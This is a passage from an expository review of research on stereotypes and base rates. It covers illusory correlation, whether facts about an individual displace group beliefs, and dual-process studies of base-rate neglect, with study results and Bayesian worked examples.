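The effect depends on how well people have learned the cases. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) report that a 1990 meta-analysis by Mullen and Johnson found stronger illusory correlations when participants had more to remember. Eder and colleagues' own research found a stronger effect in people with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). They point out that someone who remembered every statement would see that the groups were equal, so this does not favour one account of memory over another.

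More experience with the groups can remove the effect. In *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear*, Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' opinions as they learned about the groups, and found that the bias against the minority developed and then faded. Bott and Meiser found that people were much less likely to be misled when they could choose which information to look at. In most experiments, participants read a fixed list, which may make the effect look more common than it is among people who can seek out more information. But many people have little contact with a minority and do not look for more.

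The largest tests are four preregistered experiments by Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, each with more than 1,200 participants. Participants read 24 statements about one of two invented groups, the Niffians and the Laapians, and 12 about the other, with the same proportion of good acts in both. For half the participants two thirds of the acts were good, and for the other half two thirds were bad. The mostly bad condition matters because people tend to like whatever they have met more often. Familiarity alone could explain a preference for the larger group when most acts are good, but not a preference for the smaller group when most acts are bad.

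All four experiments found a small illusory correlation in participants' ratings of the groups. When most acts were good, participants preferred the larger group by 0.1 to 0.2 points on an eight-point scale. When most acts were bad, they tended to prefer the smaller group, but this preference was statistically significant in only two of the experiments.

Hamilton and Gifford had reported that people overestimated the smaller group's share of bad acts when most acts were good, but people's estimates did not show this pattern in any of the four experiments. The wording of the question may explain this in the first two, where people estimated the number of good acts and some may have forgotten that the groups differed in size. In the last two, people estimated percentages, and their estimates for the two groups did not differ significantly.

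Van Dessel and colleagues also used three indirect measures of liking, such as how quickly people could sort a group's names together with pleasant words. None of these showed an illusory correlation overall. The researchers concluded that people do not form a false belief while reading, but try to tell the groups apart only when someone asks for their opinion, and then guess. This fits the evidence on guessing from the memory experiments. But two of the three indirect measures were so unreliable that they might have missed a real effect. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the sorting task, which showed only a preference for the larger group, whether most acts were good or bad.

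### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Exaggeration and illusory correlation respond to different changes in the evidence. Bordalo and colleagues' formula depends on the share of each group that has a trait, not on the number of people a judge has met. In Hamilton and Gifford's experiment, 69% of each group's acts were good, so every ratio between the groups' shares was 1 and the formula predicts accurate beliefs. Doubling the number of statements about Group B should not affect exaggeration, but it should remove the illusory correlation, because neither group would then be rare. Replacing the boys' green shirts with blue ones should change the exaggeration but not the illusory correlation, because it changes which colours distinguish the groups and leaves their sizes the same.

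Experience should also affect illusory correlation and exaggeration differently. Illusory correlation faded in Murphy and colleagues' experiments as people learned more. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, people exaggerate even though they have the correct figures in memory, so seeing more cases with the same proportions would not help.

Allowing for chance in small samples works against exaggeration. Suppose 8 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from another have some trait. Laplace's rule puts the rates in the whole groups at 75% and 42%, a smaller difference than in the samples. Allowing for chance therefore cannot by itself explain why people exaggerate what they have seen.

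The political surveys are the best evidence that exaggeration shapes beliefs about real groups. They show that the beliefs have the form the model predicts, but not that selective recall produced them. Campaigns and news reports emphasize what divides the parties, so someone who remembered all of that coverage perfectly could form the same exaggerated beliefs.

The case for illusory correlation outside the laboratory is weaker. Nearly all the experiments used invented groups, and the mechanism depends only on how rare the group and the behaviour are. It would therefore give all small groups the same stereotype, yet people have quite different images of librarians and pilots. It also implies that a person who lives mostly among members of a national minority should think well of them, since they are the common group for that person. To test this, researchers would need to know whom people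 meet, not just how large each group is in the country.

Mullen and Johnson (1995), in *Cognitive Representation in Ethnophaulisms and Illusory Correlation in Stereotyping*, tried to connect the laboratory effect with real groups by looking at ethnic slurs. They started from earlier findings that slurs for smaller ethnic groups are less complex, which suggests that people picture these groups through a single typical member. This fits the idea that group size affects stereotypes. But smaller groups may have less varied slurs because fewer people talk about them, and a simple image of a group is not necessarily false or worse.

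## Does information about a person displace beliefs about the group?

If people judge by resemblance, a few facts about a person should lead them to neglect their beliefs about the person's group, as the sketch of Tom W. led people to neglect the sizes of the fields. If stereotypes work as base rates, people should give those beliefs their proper weight, and the beliefs should matter less only when the facts about the person are strong enough to largely settle the judgment. In the experiments that test this, the stereotype usually supplies the prior odds, so giving it too little weight is base-rate neglect.

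### Assertive men and assertive women

Anne Locksley and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 1980, using the stereotype that men are more assertive than women. Participants judged how likely a man or a woman was to be assertive. According to Solanki, some knew only the person's sex, while others also read about an act that was either irrelevant to assertiveness, such as buying a book, or assertive, such as complaining to a store manager. Participants rated the man as more assertive than the woman when they knew only the person's sex or had also read about an irrelevant act. When they had read about an assertive act, they rated the two about equally.

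Locksley and colleagues followed this in 1982 with a less sensitive pair of categories, people who are active by day and people who are active by night. Participants again seemed to disregard the category once they had facts about the person, which the researchers called "an instance of the base-rate fallacy" in their paper's subtitle.

Equal ratings can be correct, even though they look like neglect, if the same act is stronger evidence about a woman than about a man, as with the two hospital colleagues. Suppose someone believes that 60% of men and 40% of women are assertive, and that women rarely complain to store managers unless they are assertive. If a complaint multiplies a man's odds of being assertive by four and a woman's by nine, both become 6:1, so a person who fully applies the stereotype should still rate the two equally.

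Rasinski, Crocker and Hastie raised this objection in 1985. They repeated the experiment and also asked participants how common they believed assertiveness was in each sex and how often people did the things described. The ratings came out as before, with no significant difference between the man and the woman after an assertive act. But participants thought the act was stronger evidence about a woman than about a man. Participants also changed their minds less than they should have given their own estimates, which means they relied slightly too much on the stereotype.

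Small samples can also hide a stereotype's effect. If participants had believed that 52% of men and 48% of women were assertive, an act with a likelihood ratio of 4 should have left a gap of only 2.6 percentage points between their estimates for a man and a woman. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss such a gap, and researchers might then report that the stereotype had no effect.

### Details that seem informative

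People's responses to irrelevant facts are better evidence of neglect. Such facts have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not change the prior odds. In a 1981 experiment by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, participants expected an engineering student to tolerate stronger electric shocks than a music student. The expected difference shrank when they also learned an irrelevant fact about the student, such as that he was Catholic. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

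In Locksley's study, however, the irrelevant fact that someone had bought a book did not weaken participants' use of the sex stereotype. Hilton and Fein offered an explanation in 1989, which they summarize in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members* (Fein and Hilton, 1992). Some facts, such as buying a notebook before class, are useless for almost any judgment about a person. Others, such as how someone gets on with their parents, help with many judgments but not the one at hand. In three studies, the first kind barely weakened the stereotype, while the second kind weakened it consistently. Buying a book is a fact of the first kind, so its lack of effect on Locksley's participants is not surprising.

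The same distinction fits the engineer-lawyer experiment. The sketch of Dick as able, motivated and well liked gave the kind of detail that usually helps in judging people, but it didn't help distinguish an engineer from a lawyer. If Kahneman and Tversky had instead written that Dick bought a notebook on Tuesday, more participants might have used the base rate.

Fein and Hilton wanted to know why such details have this effect. They imagine a patient who pictures the typical doctor as competent, white-haired and of average height, and then meets one who is very tall and completely bald. Neither feature is evidence of medical skill, but they make the doctor seem less typical, and the patient may become less willing to apply a good opinion of doctors in general to this one. To test this idea, they gave Democrats and Republicans useless information about a political candidate. Details of a kind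 that is generally helpful made the candidate seem less typical of his party, and participants' opinion of the party then predicted less well whether they would vote for him. The more a detail reduced the candidate's typicality, the more it weakened the link between opinion of the party and willingness to vote for him.

A voting intention is not a probability, so Bayes' rule does not determine how closely it should follow opinions of a party. The averages in such studies also don't show how individuals responded. Fein and Hilton point out that some people may read a favourable meaning into a useless detail and others an unfavourable one. The average would then move towards the middle even if nobody had set the group belief aside. Either way, people mistakenly treat a useless detail as evidence.

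How typical a person seems can even lead people to rely less on a group belief when they ought to rely on it more. In an experiment reported in *Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (Lambert, 1995), participants formed an impression of 50 men or 50 women from their scores on a test of perceptual and motor skill, then judged new members of the group. Some participants saw scores that were similar, while others saw scores that varied widely. Those who had seen the uniform group were quicker to recognize an unusual newcomer as atypical, which made them less likely to use their impression of the group to judge that person.

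Bayes' rule generally implies the opposite. Suppose a group averages 50 points, a new member scores 70 on a test whose typical error is 10 points, and abilities and errors both follow a bell curve. If members' true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate of the newcomer's ability is 54, because the score was probably lucky. If the standard deviation is 20, the best estimate is 66. The estimate should therefore be closer to the group's average when its members are more alike. The participants' behavior is more defensible if they took a very unusual score as a sign that the newcomer did not belong with the others.

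Facts about a person may displace only part of a stereotype. *Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (1990) reports that participants kept using a stereotype to judge traits that the person's behavior revealed nothing about. For example, learning that an engineer is generous might not change people's assumption that the engineer is good at math.

### Stronger and weaker facts

Joachim Krueger and Myron Rothbart (1988) varied how much a person's behavior revealed about their aggressiveness. Participants rated the aggressiveness of a construction worker or a housewife who had bought a bestselling author's latest book, complained to a store manager about a product, or beaten his or her child. By Bayes' rule, the person's occupation should affect the rating most when they had bought the book and least when they had beaten their child.

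Solanki places this study among those in which participants generally disregarded the category once they knew anything about the person, but other psychologists often cite it as evidence that a strong stereotype keeps some influence alongside a single act. Even if the stereotype had no influence after the beating, that would not amount to neglect, since hardly anything could make a person who beats a child seem unaggressive. The complaint is the informative case, but judging it fairly requires knowing how aggressive participants thought people in each occupation were. Researchers cannot safely assume that participants held the expected stereotype. In Solanki's own pretest, her students in Michigan did not think that aggressive people were more common among construction workers than among people in general, so she dropped that category from her main experiments.

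Nelson, Biernat and Manis (1990) asked people to estimate an easily measured trait, the height of men and women in photographs. Knowing a person's sex helps because men are taller on average and a photograph is an imperfect guide to height. Suppose men average 175 cm, women average 162 cm, and a photograph alone suggests 170 cm. If the photograph and the group average are equally reliable, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 172.5 cm for a man and 166 cm for a woman.

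The experimenters then told participants that the men and women in the photographs had been matched for height, and advised them to judge each picture individually. Because the groups were matched, the best estimates for a man and a woman who looked equally tall should have been the same. Participants still judged the men taller. They had plenty of information about each person, but still used a group difference that did not exist in the set they were judging.

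In 1996 Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard pooled the experiments then available. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) reports that in these experiments, highly relevant facts about a person had an average correlation of .71 with participants' judgments, even when participants also knew the person's group. Group membership had an average correlation of .25 when participants knew nothing else. Squaring these correlations shows that the facts account for about 50% of the variation in judgments and the group for about 6%. In his SPSP post, Jussim quotes Kunda and Thagard's description of the effect of clear information about the individual as "massive". He concludes that people apply stereotypes approximately rationally, relying on them when they know little else and hardly at all when they know something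 clear and relevant.

These averages show that people don't judge individuals by their group alone. They don't show that people give the group the correct weight, because the size of each effect depends on the materials the experimenters chose. A researcher who contrasts beating a child with buying a book will find a larger effect of behavior than one who contrasts two kinds of complaint. The two correlations also don't measure how differently people judge two individuals who have done the same thing but belong to different groups, which is what matters most for stereotyping. Even if facts about individuals generally matter far more than group membership, a highly qualified man and an equally qualified woman can still receive different ratings.

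### An association test after the facts are known

A person's actual profession is the clearest information about whether they are a doctor. Cao and Banaji (2016) introduced participants to Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*. The 574 participants in the first experiment were volunteers at Project Implicit, a website that offers tests of unconscious associations. They rated who was the doctor on a scale from −3 (definitely Jonathan) through 0 (both equally likely) to 3 (definitely Elizabeth).

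They also took an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as fast as they can using two keys. In one part, "Jonathan" shares a key with "doctor" and "Elizabeth" with "nurse", and in another part the pairings are swapped. The score is the difference between a person's average response times in the two parts, divided by the spread of that person's response times. In this experiment, a negative score meant someone was faster when "Jonathan" shared a key with "doctor".

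Before learning any facts, most participants chose the midpoint of the rating scale, and the average rating was only −0.30. The average score on the test of implicit beliefs was −0.43, a much stronger tendency relative to the spread among participants. Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. Their average rating rose to 2.64, so they had understood and accepted the fact, but their average test score was −0.20, which still favored Jonathan. Cao and Banaji concluded that people's implicit beliefs had incorporated facts that fitted the stereotype but not facts that contradicted it.

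Three more experiments varied the people and professions. One used the invented names Lapper and Affina, in case familiar names made participants think of men and women in general, and the last used two men.

| People and professions | Participants | Test score before | After learning that the first was the doctor or scientist | After learning that the second was | Difference between the last two |
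|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan and Elizabeth, doctor and nurse | 574 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| Richard and Jennifer, scientist and artist | 808 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| Lapper (a man) and Affina (a woman), doctor and nurse | 659 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| Matthew and Benjamin, scientist and artist | 1,417 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Cao and Banaji treat the comparison between two men as decisive, because it was the only one in which the scores ended on the correct side of zero whichever way the facts pointed. But the last column shows that learning who had which job moved the scores at least as much for a man and a woman as for two men. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the scores for Elizabeth stayed on the wrong side because they started further from zero, and one short fact shifts scores on this test only slightly, whoever it is about.

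The control group in the first experiment, which learned only where Jonathan and Elizabeth had been on vacation, supports this reading. Its average moved from −0.43 to −0.30, since people usually score closer to zero the second time they take the test. Compared with −0.30, learning that Jonathan was the doctor shifted the score by 0.13, and learning that Elizabeth was the doctor shifted it by 0.10 in the opposite direction. Cao and Banaji also looked separately at people whose first score had been close to zero. Among them, only the fact that fitted the stereotype had a detectable effect in the first experiment, but only the fact that contradicted it did in the experiment with Lapper and Affina.

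The test measures how quickly people respond to pairings, and a response time is not an estimate of probability. Someone may know that Elizabeth is the doctor and still respond faster when a man's name is paired with "doctor", because they have met that combination more often. Cao and Banaji say that their data do not allow a formal Bayesian analysis. A score of −0.20 is therefore evidence that a stereotype can stay active in memory after a person has accepted a fact that makes it irrelevant, not that participants in some sense believed Jonathan was the doctor. This could matter when people decide in a hurry. Cao and Banaji cite research by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales in which scores on such a test predicted people's bias towards hiring men for a mathematical task, and their failure to correct it after seeing evidence that the sexes performed equally well.

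Richer information about a person can push the scores below zero. In *A Theory of Reliance on Individuating Information and Stereotypes in Implicit Judgments*, Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues (2022) tested American students' implicit judgments of two men, Jamal and Luke, whose names the students would recognize as typically Black and typically White. Positive scores meant that students responded faster when the pairings fitted racial stereotypes.

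| Stereotype tested | Participants | No information | Facts that fit the stereotype | Facts that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal athletic, Luke intelligent | 128 | 0.17 | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| Jamal unintelligent, Luke intelligent | 156 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.25 |

In the condition shown in the last column for the first study, students read that Jamal loved organic chemistry, played chess and read in the library, while Luke ran half-marathons and lifted weights. Their responses followed the descriptions and went against the stereotype. In two further studies, Rubinstein and colleagues found that reading about such individuals, even eight, did not detectably change students' associations with Black and White people in general. That is reasonable, since a handful of people is little evidence about a group of millions.

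Rubinstein and colleagues propose that facts about a person override a stereotype when the facts are highly informative, the stereotype concerns something people have to infer (such as intelligence) rather than see (such as clothing), and the groups are not men and women. The exception for sex may be unnecessary. The contradicting facts lowered the scores by 0.41 and 0.45, about twice the effect of a stated profession in Cao and Banaji's experiments. But had the scores started at 0.43, as they did for Jonathan and Elizabeth, they would have fallen only to about zero. Rubinstein and Jussim acknowledge this possibility in their 2025 review, noting that the sex stereotypes in these studies were often stronger to begin with.

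The same review pools 14 studies that used facts contradicting a stereotype. The average bias on the association test was 0.71 standard deviations among people who knew only the group and 0.08 among people who had also learned the facts. This is a large reduction, but a measure that fully reflected the facts would have turned clearly negative, because they contradicted the stereotype. People's direct ratings in those studies did turn negative, by between 0.63 and 2.39 standard deviations.

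Some of this difference probably comes from the test rather than from stereotypes. In another study, participants compared a strong and a weak college applicant of the same race, so no racial stereotype could favour either one. The difference in quality had an effect of 1.00 standard deviation on the association test but between 2.33 and 3.69 on direct ratings. Rubinstein and Jussim warn that the test may contain more random error than ratings do, and that response times may be harder to change than opinions. They also note that ratings have a weakness, because participants can see which answer the experimenter would consider correct.

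### Using the group when it no longer matters

Facts about a person sometimes make group membership completely irrelevant. Suppose a charity invites medical professionals to an event and considers only whether each is a doctor or a nurse. It invites 90% of doctors and 10% of nurses. If two thirds of the men and one third of the women are doctors, a man has a 63% chance of an invitation and a woman 37%. But a male doctor and a female doctor both have a 90% chance. Sex affects the invitation only through profession, so it carries no further information once the profession is known:

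P(invited | doctor, man) = P(invited | doctor, woman) = P(invited | doctor)

This differs from the case of the two hospital colleagues, where the man or woman had only done something more typical of a doctor. That left the person's profession uncertain, so their sex was still relevant to judging it.

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji used the charity story in 2017, in a series of experiments with 5,138 people recruited online. They used the term "base-rate intrusion" for letting the group affect a judgment in such a case. This makes the judgment both inaccurate and unfair, so people cannot defend it by saying that accuracy and fairness conflict. In the first experiment, participants read that more men than women would be invited, and rated how likely particular people were to receive an invitation, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

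| Person | Average rating, Experiment 1 | Average rating, Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 3.70 | 4.46 |
| Female nurse | 5.58 | 4.61 |
| Male doctor | 6.18 | 5.76 |
| Female doctor | 4.36 | 5.51 |

In Experiment 1, ratings for two people in the same profession differed by almost two points on a seven-point scale. A second experiment found similar errors with stories about race, nationality and age.

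Participants favoured whoever fitted the image of the profession, which meant the man among doctors and the woman among nurses. This is odd, because if they had simply carried over the fact that more men are invited, they would have rated the man higher in both professions. Participants who read a parallel story about a spoon factory did something like that. In the story, metal spoons were less likely to break, and the factory decided what to keep by looking only at whether a spoon was broken. Participants rated metal spoons higher than plastic ones whether the spoons were intact (6.52 against 5.10) or broken (4.91 against 3.73), though some may have thought that a real factory would value the metal.

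Participants even rated the female nurse as more likely to be invited than the female doctor, although the charity preferred doctors. In Experiment 3, where each participant rated a nurse and a doctor of the same sex, the female nurse received an average rating of 5.81 and the female doctor 3.82. Participants seem to have been answering a different question, such as how likely a nurse is to be a woman. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji considered that possibility, which would be a form of the inverse fallacy. They also repeated the first experiment, checking that participants had understood the story, and found the same result.

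But people can understand a story and still replace a hard question with an easier one, which Kahneman calls attribute substitution. A female nurse fits a familiar picture, and people may judge how well she fits it instead of how likely an invitation is. If so, the same habit makes people neglect the sizes of the fields when they judge Tom W. and bring in sex when they judge a nurse. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by asking other people to rate how typical each person is of the profession.

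The three changes in Experiment 4 fit this reading. The experimenters removed the statements that more men than women would be invited and that doctors tend to be men and nurses women. They also identified each person individually, making clear which facts were given and which one participants had to judge. The gap between the male and female nurses fell from 1.88 points to 0.15, and the gap between the doctors fell from 1.82 to 0.25. Participants also now rated both doctors above both nurses, as the story required.

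Later experiments in the series tried the changes singly and in pairs, which reduced the error but did not remove it. Comparing the results tentatively suggested that identifying the individuals and leaving out the statement about men's and women's professions helped most. Participants would still have known, after either change, that doctors are more often men. But leaving out the statement removed a hint that the experimenters considered it relevant, similar to the hint given by crediting Jack's description to a psychologist. Conversational hints can therefore lead people to rely too much on a group statistic as well as too little.

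Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji argue that their original version is closer to everyday life, where people see unequal outcomes all around them and often learn little about the people they meet. The point about unequal outcomes is plausible. But people seldom hear a general statement about men and women just before judging a particular nurse, so the size of the effect in Experiment 1 is probably not typical of ordinary judgments.

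### Conditions for each error

People rely too little on their beliefs about a group when they learn personal details that seem revealing but are irrelevant to the question. They also do so when asked directly whether a man or a woman is more likely to be the doctor and allowed to answer "equally likely". Most of Cao and Banaji's participants chose that answer, although they surely knew that more men than women are doctors. A wish to be fair is a more likely reason than ignorance or faulty arithmetic. When Cao and colleagues asked for percentages in their 2018 experiments, participants rated the man as much more likely to be the doctor.

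People rely too much on a person's group when another fact has made the group irrelevant but something still draws attention to it. In the charity story, this was the experimenters' statement about men and women, and in the height experiment it was the photographs. Fast responses can also still reflect a group association after people learn facts about the person, at least when those facts are brief and the association is strong.

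When the facts about a person are clear and relevant, people rely on them heavily, as Bayes' rule requires. The weight they give the group also seems to fall gradually as they learn more about the person. Rubinstein and Jussim describe a study in which participants saw no college application, a partial one or a full one, and racial bias on the association test declined with each step, though a later study did not find this pattern. Solanki asked participants questions such as how likely it was that Tom is smart, given that he is Asian and got an A in mathematics. She compared their answers with figures calculated from each participant's other beliefs. Across two experiments with 1,130 people, answers followed Bayes' rule more closely when participants had both kinds of information than when they knew only the group. Her measure was again a correlation, so it cannot show whether the answers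 were too high or too low.

The hardest cases to assess are intermediate ones, in which a person's act is informative but not conclusive and the group should still make a substantial difference to the judgment. Rasinski, Crocker and Hastie measured participants' own beliefs in such a case and found that they relied slightly too much on the stereotype. Locksley and colleagues had found no reliance on it in very similar ratings.

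## Is base-rate neglect a failure of intuition or of reflection?

People who give a base rate too little weight may never have thought about it, or they may have noticed it and chosen the stereotyped answer anyway. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the final answer alone.

The usual explanation comes from dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two types. Type 1 thinking is fast, automatic and needs little working memory, while Type 2 thinking is slow, deliberate and depends on working memory. In the version that Evans and Stanovich (2013) and Kahneman support, Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which Type 2 thinking sometimes corrects. For example, when people read a description of a well-spoken man absorbed in his career, they immediately think of a doctor. In this version, learning that he comes from a sample of 995 nurses and 5 doctors changes their answer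 only if they make an effort to think about it.

The best remedy depends partly on why people neglect the base rate. If they overlook it because they answer too quickly, giving them time and a reason to think should help. If they sense that it matters but find the stereotype more convincing, practice might strengthen their intuition about the base rate, and short training can change people's first answers. People who don't know that group sizes matter need to learn the rule, because they won't discover it just by thinking longer.

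### Conflict problems

Researchers study this with conflict problems, such as the sample of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, in which the description suggests one category and the base rate favours the other. Swapping the numbers produces a no-conflict problem, because the description and the base rate then both point to "doctor". Someone who never considered the base rate would have no reason to treat the two versions differently.

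Researchers compare how often people choose the larger group, how long they take and how confident they are. Some also ask participants to answer twice, first immediately and then with as much time as they like. For the first answer, they sometimes set a strict time limit or occupy participants' working memory with a second task.

Researchers usually count the larger group as the correct answer. This is reasonable with 995 nurses and 5 doctors, since only an extremely telling description could outweigh those numbers. But a few descriptions do. In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) note that someone who has given birth to two children must be a woman, however few women the sample contains, so they used only moderately telling descriptions.

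### Signs that people notice the base rate

De Neys and Glumicic (2008), in *Conflict monitoring in dual process theories of thinking*, asked people to think aloud as they solved such problems. Those who gave the stereotyped answer hardly ever mentioned the group sizes. Yet people took longer over conflict problems than no-conflict problems, even when they gave the stereotyped answer. They also looked back at the group sizes more often in conflict problems.

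De Neys and colleagues then asked 247 Belgian students to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The students chose the larger group in 20% of conflict problems and 95% of no-conflict problems. When they gave the stereotyped answer to a conflict problem, they were about 10 points less confident than on no-conflict problems. The same descriptions appeared in both versions, so they cannot explain the drop. The drop also appeared on the first problem each student saw, so the students had not just learned from repetition to look for conflicts.

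Younger people may not notice the conflict. In another experiment, 16-year-olds were on average 67% confident in a stereotyped answer to their first conflict problem and 82% confident about a no-conflict problem. The figures for 13-year-olds were 83% and 82%, though each of these averages comes from fewer than 30 students.

De Neys and colleagues concluded that adults and older adolescents sense that the stereotyped answer is questionable. If so, they don't sense how questionable it is. In the earlier example of nurses and doctors, "doctor" had a 9% chance of being right, far below the 67% confidence of the 16-year-olds.

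Lower confidence could also come from a second thought that follows a quick stereotyped answer. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, therefore looked at people's first answers in four experiments. They told people to answer immediately, set a strict time limit, added a second task, or combined the time limit with the task. People often gave the base-rate answer first, quickly and confidently, although on the dual-process account those who end with that answer should usually have started with the stereotyped one. The results hardly varied between the four experiments.

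Other people may still need effort to resist the stereotype. In Franssens and De Neys's *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking*, people doing a second task at the same time gave fewer base-rate answers but showed signs of noticing the conflict between the stereotype and the base rate.

### Answering from beliefs or from statistics

Another method resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading it. If people take in base rates just as automatically, a base rate should interfere with their answers even when they try to ignore it.

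Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014), in *Base Rates*, told participants to answer some problems according to "beliefs" and others according to "statistics". Stereotypes interfered with answers based on statistics as strongly as base rates interfered with answers based on beliefs. If only slow thinking can handle base rates, they should not have interfered with answers based on beliefs. Under both instructions, participants were slower and less confident on problems where the stereotype and the base rate conflicted. One of the three experiments had a time limit.

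Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same method with shorter problems in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*. They thought long descriptions had obscured differences in response time in the first of the 2014 experiments. In a typical problem, students read only that a person was strong and came from a group of 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers. Each of the three experiments had between 41 and 45 students.

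The table shows the average probability students gave to the answer their instruction called for. That answer was the group that fitted the description under the "beliefs" instruction and the larger group under the "statistics" instruction.

| Group sizes | Instruction | No-conflict problems | Conflict problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 995 and 5 | Beliefs | 83.6% | 65.0% |
| About 995 and 5 | Statistics | 81.8% | 57.5% |
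| About 700 and 300 | Beliefs | 69.7% | 60.7% |
| About 700 and 300 | Statistics | 64.4% | 54.0% |
| About 70 and 30 | Beliefs | 70.5% | 61.1% |
| About 70 and 30 | Statistics | 66.7% | 52.8% |

Conflict lowered the estimates in every row. Students were also slower and less confident on conflict problems in all three experiments.

People evidently have trouble ignoring a base rate they have just read, but these experiments are weaker evidence that they process it automatically. The students saw each part of the problem for two seconds, then took about 6 to 8 seconds to answer, with no time limit. They also had to give a probability under both instructions, so some may have deliberately considered the base rate even when told to answer from their beliefs.

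### Prompting people to think

If people neglect base rates because they don't stop to think, prompting them to think should help. Obrecht and Chesney (2016), in *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, tested this with 438 American students. Before judging whether a man called Paul was a doctor or a nurse, some students rated the strength of an argument that he was a nurse because 997 of the 1,000 people in the sample were nurses. Others rated an argument that he was a doctor because of his home, interests and career. Some rated both arguments and some rated neither. All then judged Paul's occupation on a scale from 1 (very confident he is a doctor) to 6 (very confident he is a nurse).

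Rating the argument based on group sizes moved the students' average answer to conflict problems towards the base rate, from 2.57 to 2.91. Rating the argument based on the stereotype also moved it towards the base rate, from 2.61 to 2.86. Obrecht and Chesney took this as a sign that the students had deliberated, since merely reminding them of the stereotype should have moved their answers away from the base rate.

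However, the stereotype argument also lowered the average on no-conflict problems, from 4.79 to 4.59, although the description and the group sizes supported the same answer. Both changes were towards the middle of the scale, so the argument may only have made students less sure of their answers. The group-size argument provides better evidence because it had no significant effect on no-conflict problems.

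Explaining why the group sizes mattered made that argument seem stronger but did not significantly change the answers. Students with weaker number skills averaged 2.15 without any argument and 2.91 with both, while students with stronger skills averaged 2.76 and 3.19. Even 3.19 is on the "doctor" side of the scale, so the prompts reduced neglect without removing it. Obrecht and Chesney acknowledge that they did not check whether rating an argument made students deliberate.

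### People who question their first answer

Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how readily people question their first answer. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 parts? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, compared students' scores on this test with their use of base rates. They first asked 80 students in Lisbon what percentages of engineers and of lawyers would fit a description. They then chose the group sizes so that Bayes' rule, applied to each student's own estimates, gave a 25%, 50% or 75% probability that the person described was an engineer. A student who thought that 90% of engineers and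 30% of lawyers fitted the description might read about a sample of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers, which makes the correct answer 25%.

The average answers were 33%, 47% and 56%, so students used the base rates but gave them too little weight. Individual answers were off by about 20 percentage points on average. The next table shows the errors by score on the reflection test.

| Puzzles solved, out of six | Average error | Average size of error, ignoring direction |
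|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.7 points | 22.7 points |
| 2 to 4 | −3.0 points | 20.3 points |
| 5 or 6 | −11.9 points | 17.2 points |

More reflective students made smaller errors, but their errors were more often in the same direction. Less reflective students made larger errors that mostly cancelled out when averaged, as when one answer is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low.

The reflective students' answers were too low on average, which looks more like too little use of the description than the underuse of base rates that Ferreira and colleagues infer. Suppose a description is twice as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer. The correct probability that the person described is an engineer is then 25%, 50% or 75% when the sample contains about 14%, 33% or 60% engineers. Someone who ignored these base rates would always answer 67%, which is 17 points too high on average.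 Someone who ignored the description and gave the base rate would be 14 points too low on average. A general habit of giving low answers could also explain the students' errors.

Reflective people may also start with better intuitions. Thompson (2018) tested this on 224 people using the "beliefs" and "statistics" instructions, and other researchers cite the results as support.

### Picking the larger number

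Most of the evidence that people notice base rates comes from ratios such as 995 to 5. These are hard to overlook, and a person could answer "nurse" because 995 is larger than 5, without thinking about probability.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012), in *Are we good at detecting conflict during reasoning?*, varied the base-rate ratio across five experiments. When the ratio was extreme, people took about two seconds longer to give a stereotyped answer if it conflicted with the base rate. They were not reliably slower when the ratio was about 70 to 30. Nor were they slower when the problem gave no numbers and they had to rely on what they knew about the sizes of degree programmes at their university.

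Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, did find an effect at moderate ratios, using shorter problems and 63 students. Students took 5.0 seconds to give stereotyped answers that conflicted with the base rate, and their average confidence was 78%. On no-conflict problems, they took 3.6 seconds and their average confidence was 87%. The results were similar for groups of 700 and 300, 70 and 30, and 7 and 3.

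At these ratios, though, the stereotyped answer may be correct. If a creative person comes from a group of 700 nurses and 300 writers, "writer" is the better guess if creativity is more than 2.3 times as common among writers as among nurses. Someone following Bayes' rule could give that answer and still be less confident than if writers were the majority. The students gave the stereotyped answer to 90% of the conflict problems, but this does not show that they neglected the base rate.

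People could also be picking the larger number when the ratio is moderate, since 700 is still larger than 300. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, conflict lowered answers based on beliefs by about 19 points when the ratio was extreme and by only about 9 points when it was moderate. Someone who noticed only which group was larger would have no reason to react differently to the two ratios. This comparison is tentative because the experiments used different students and slightly different procedures.

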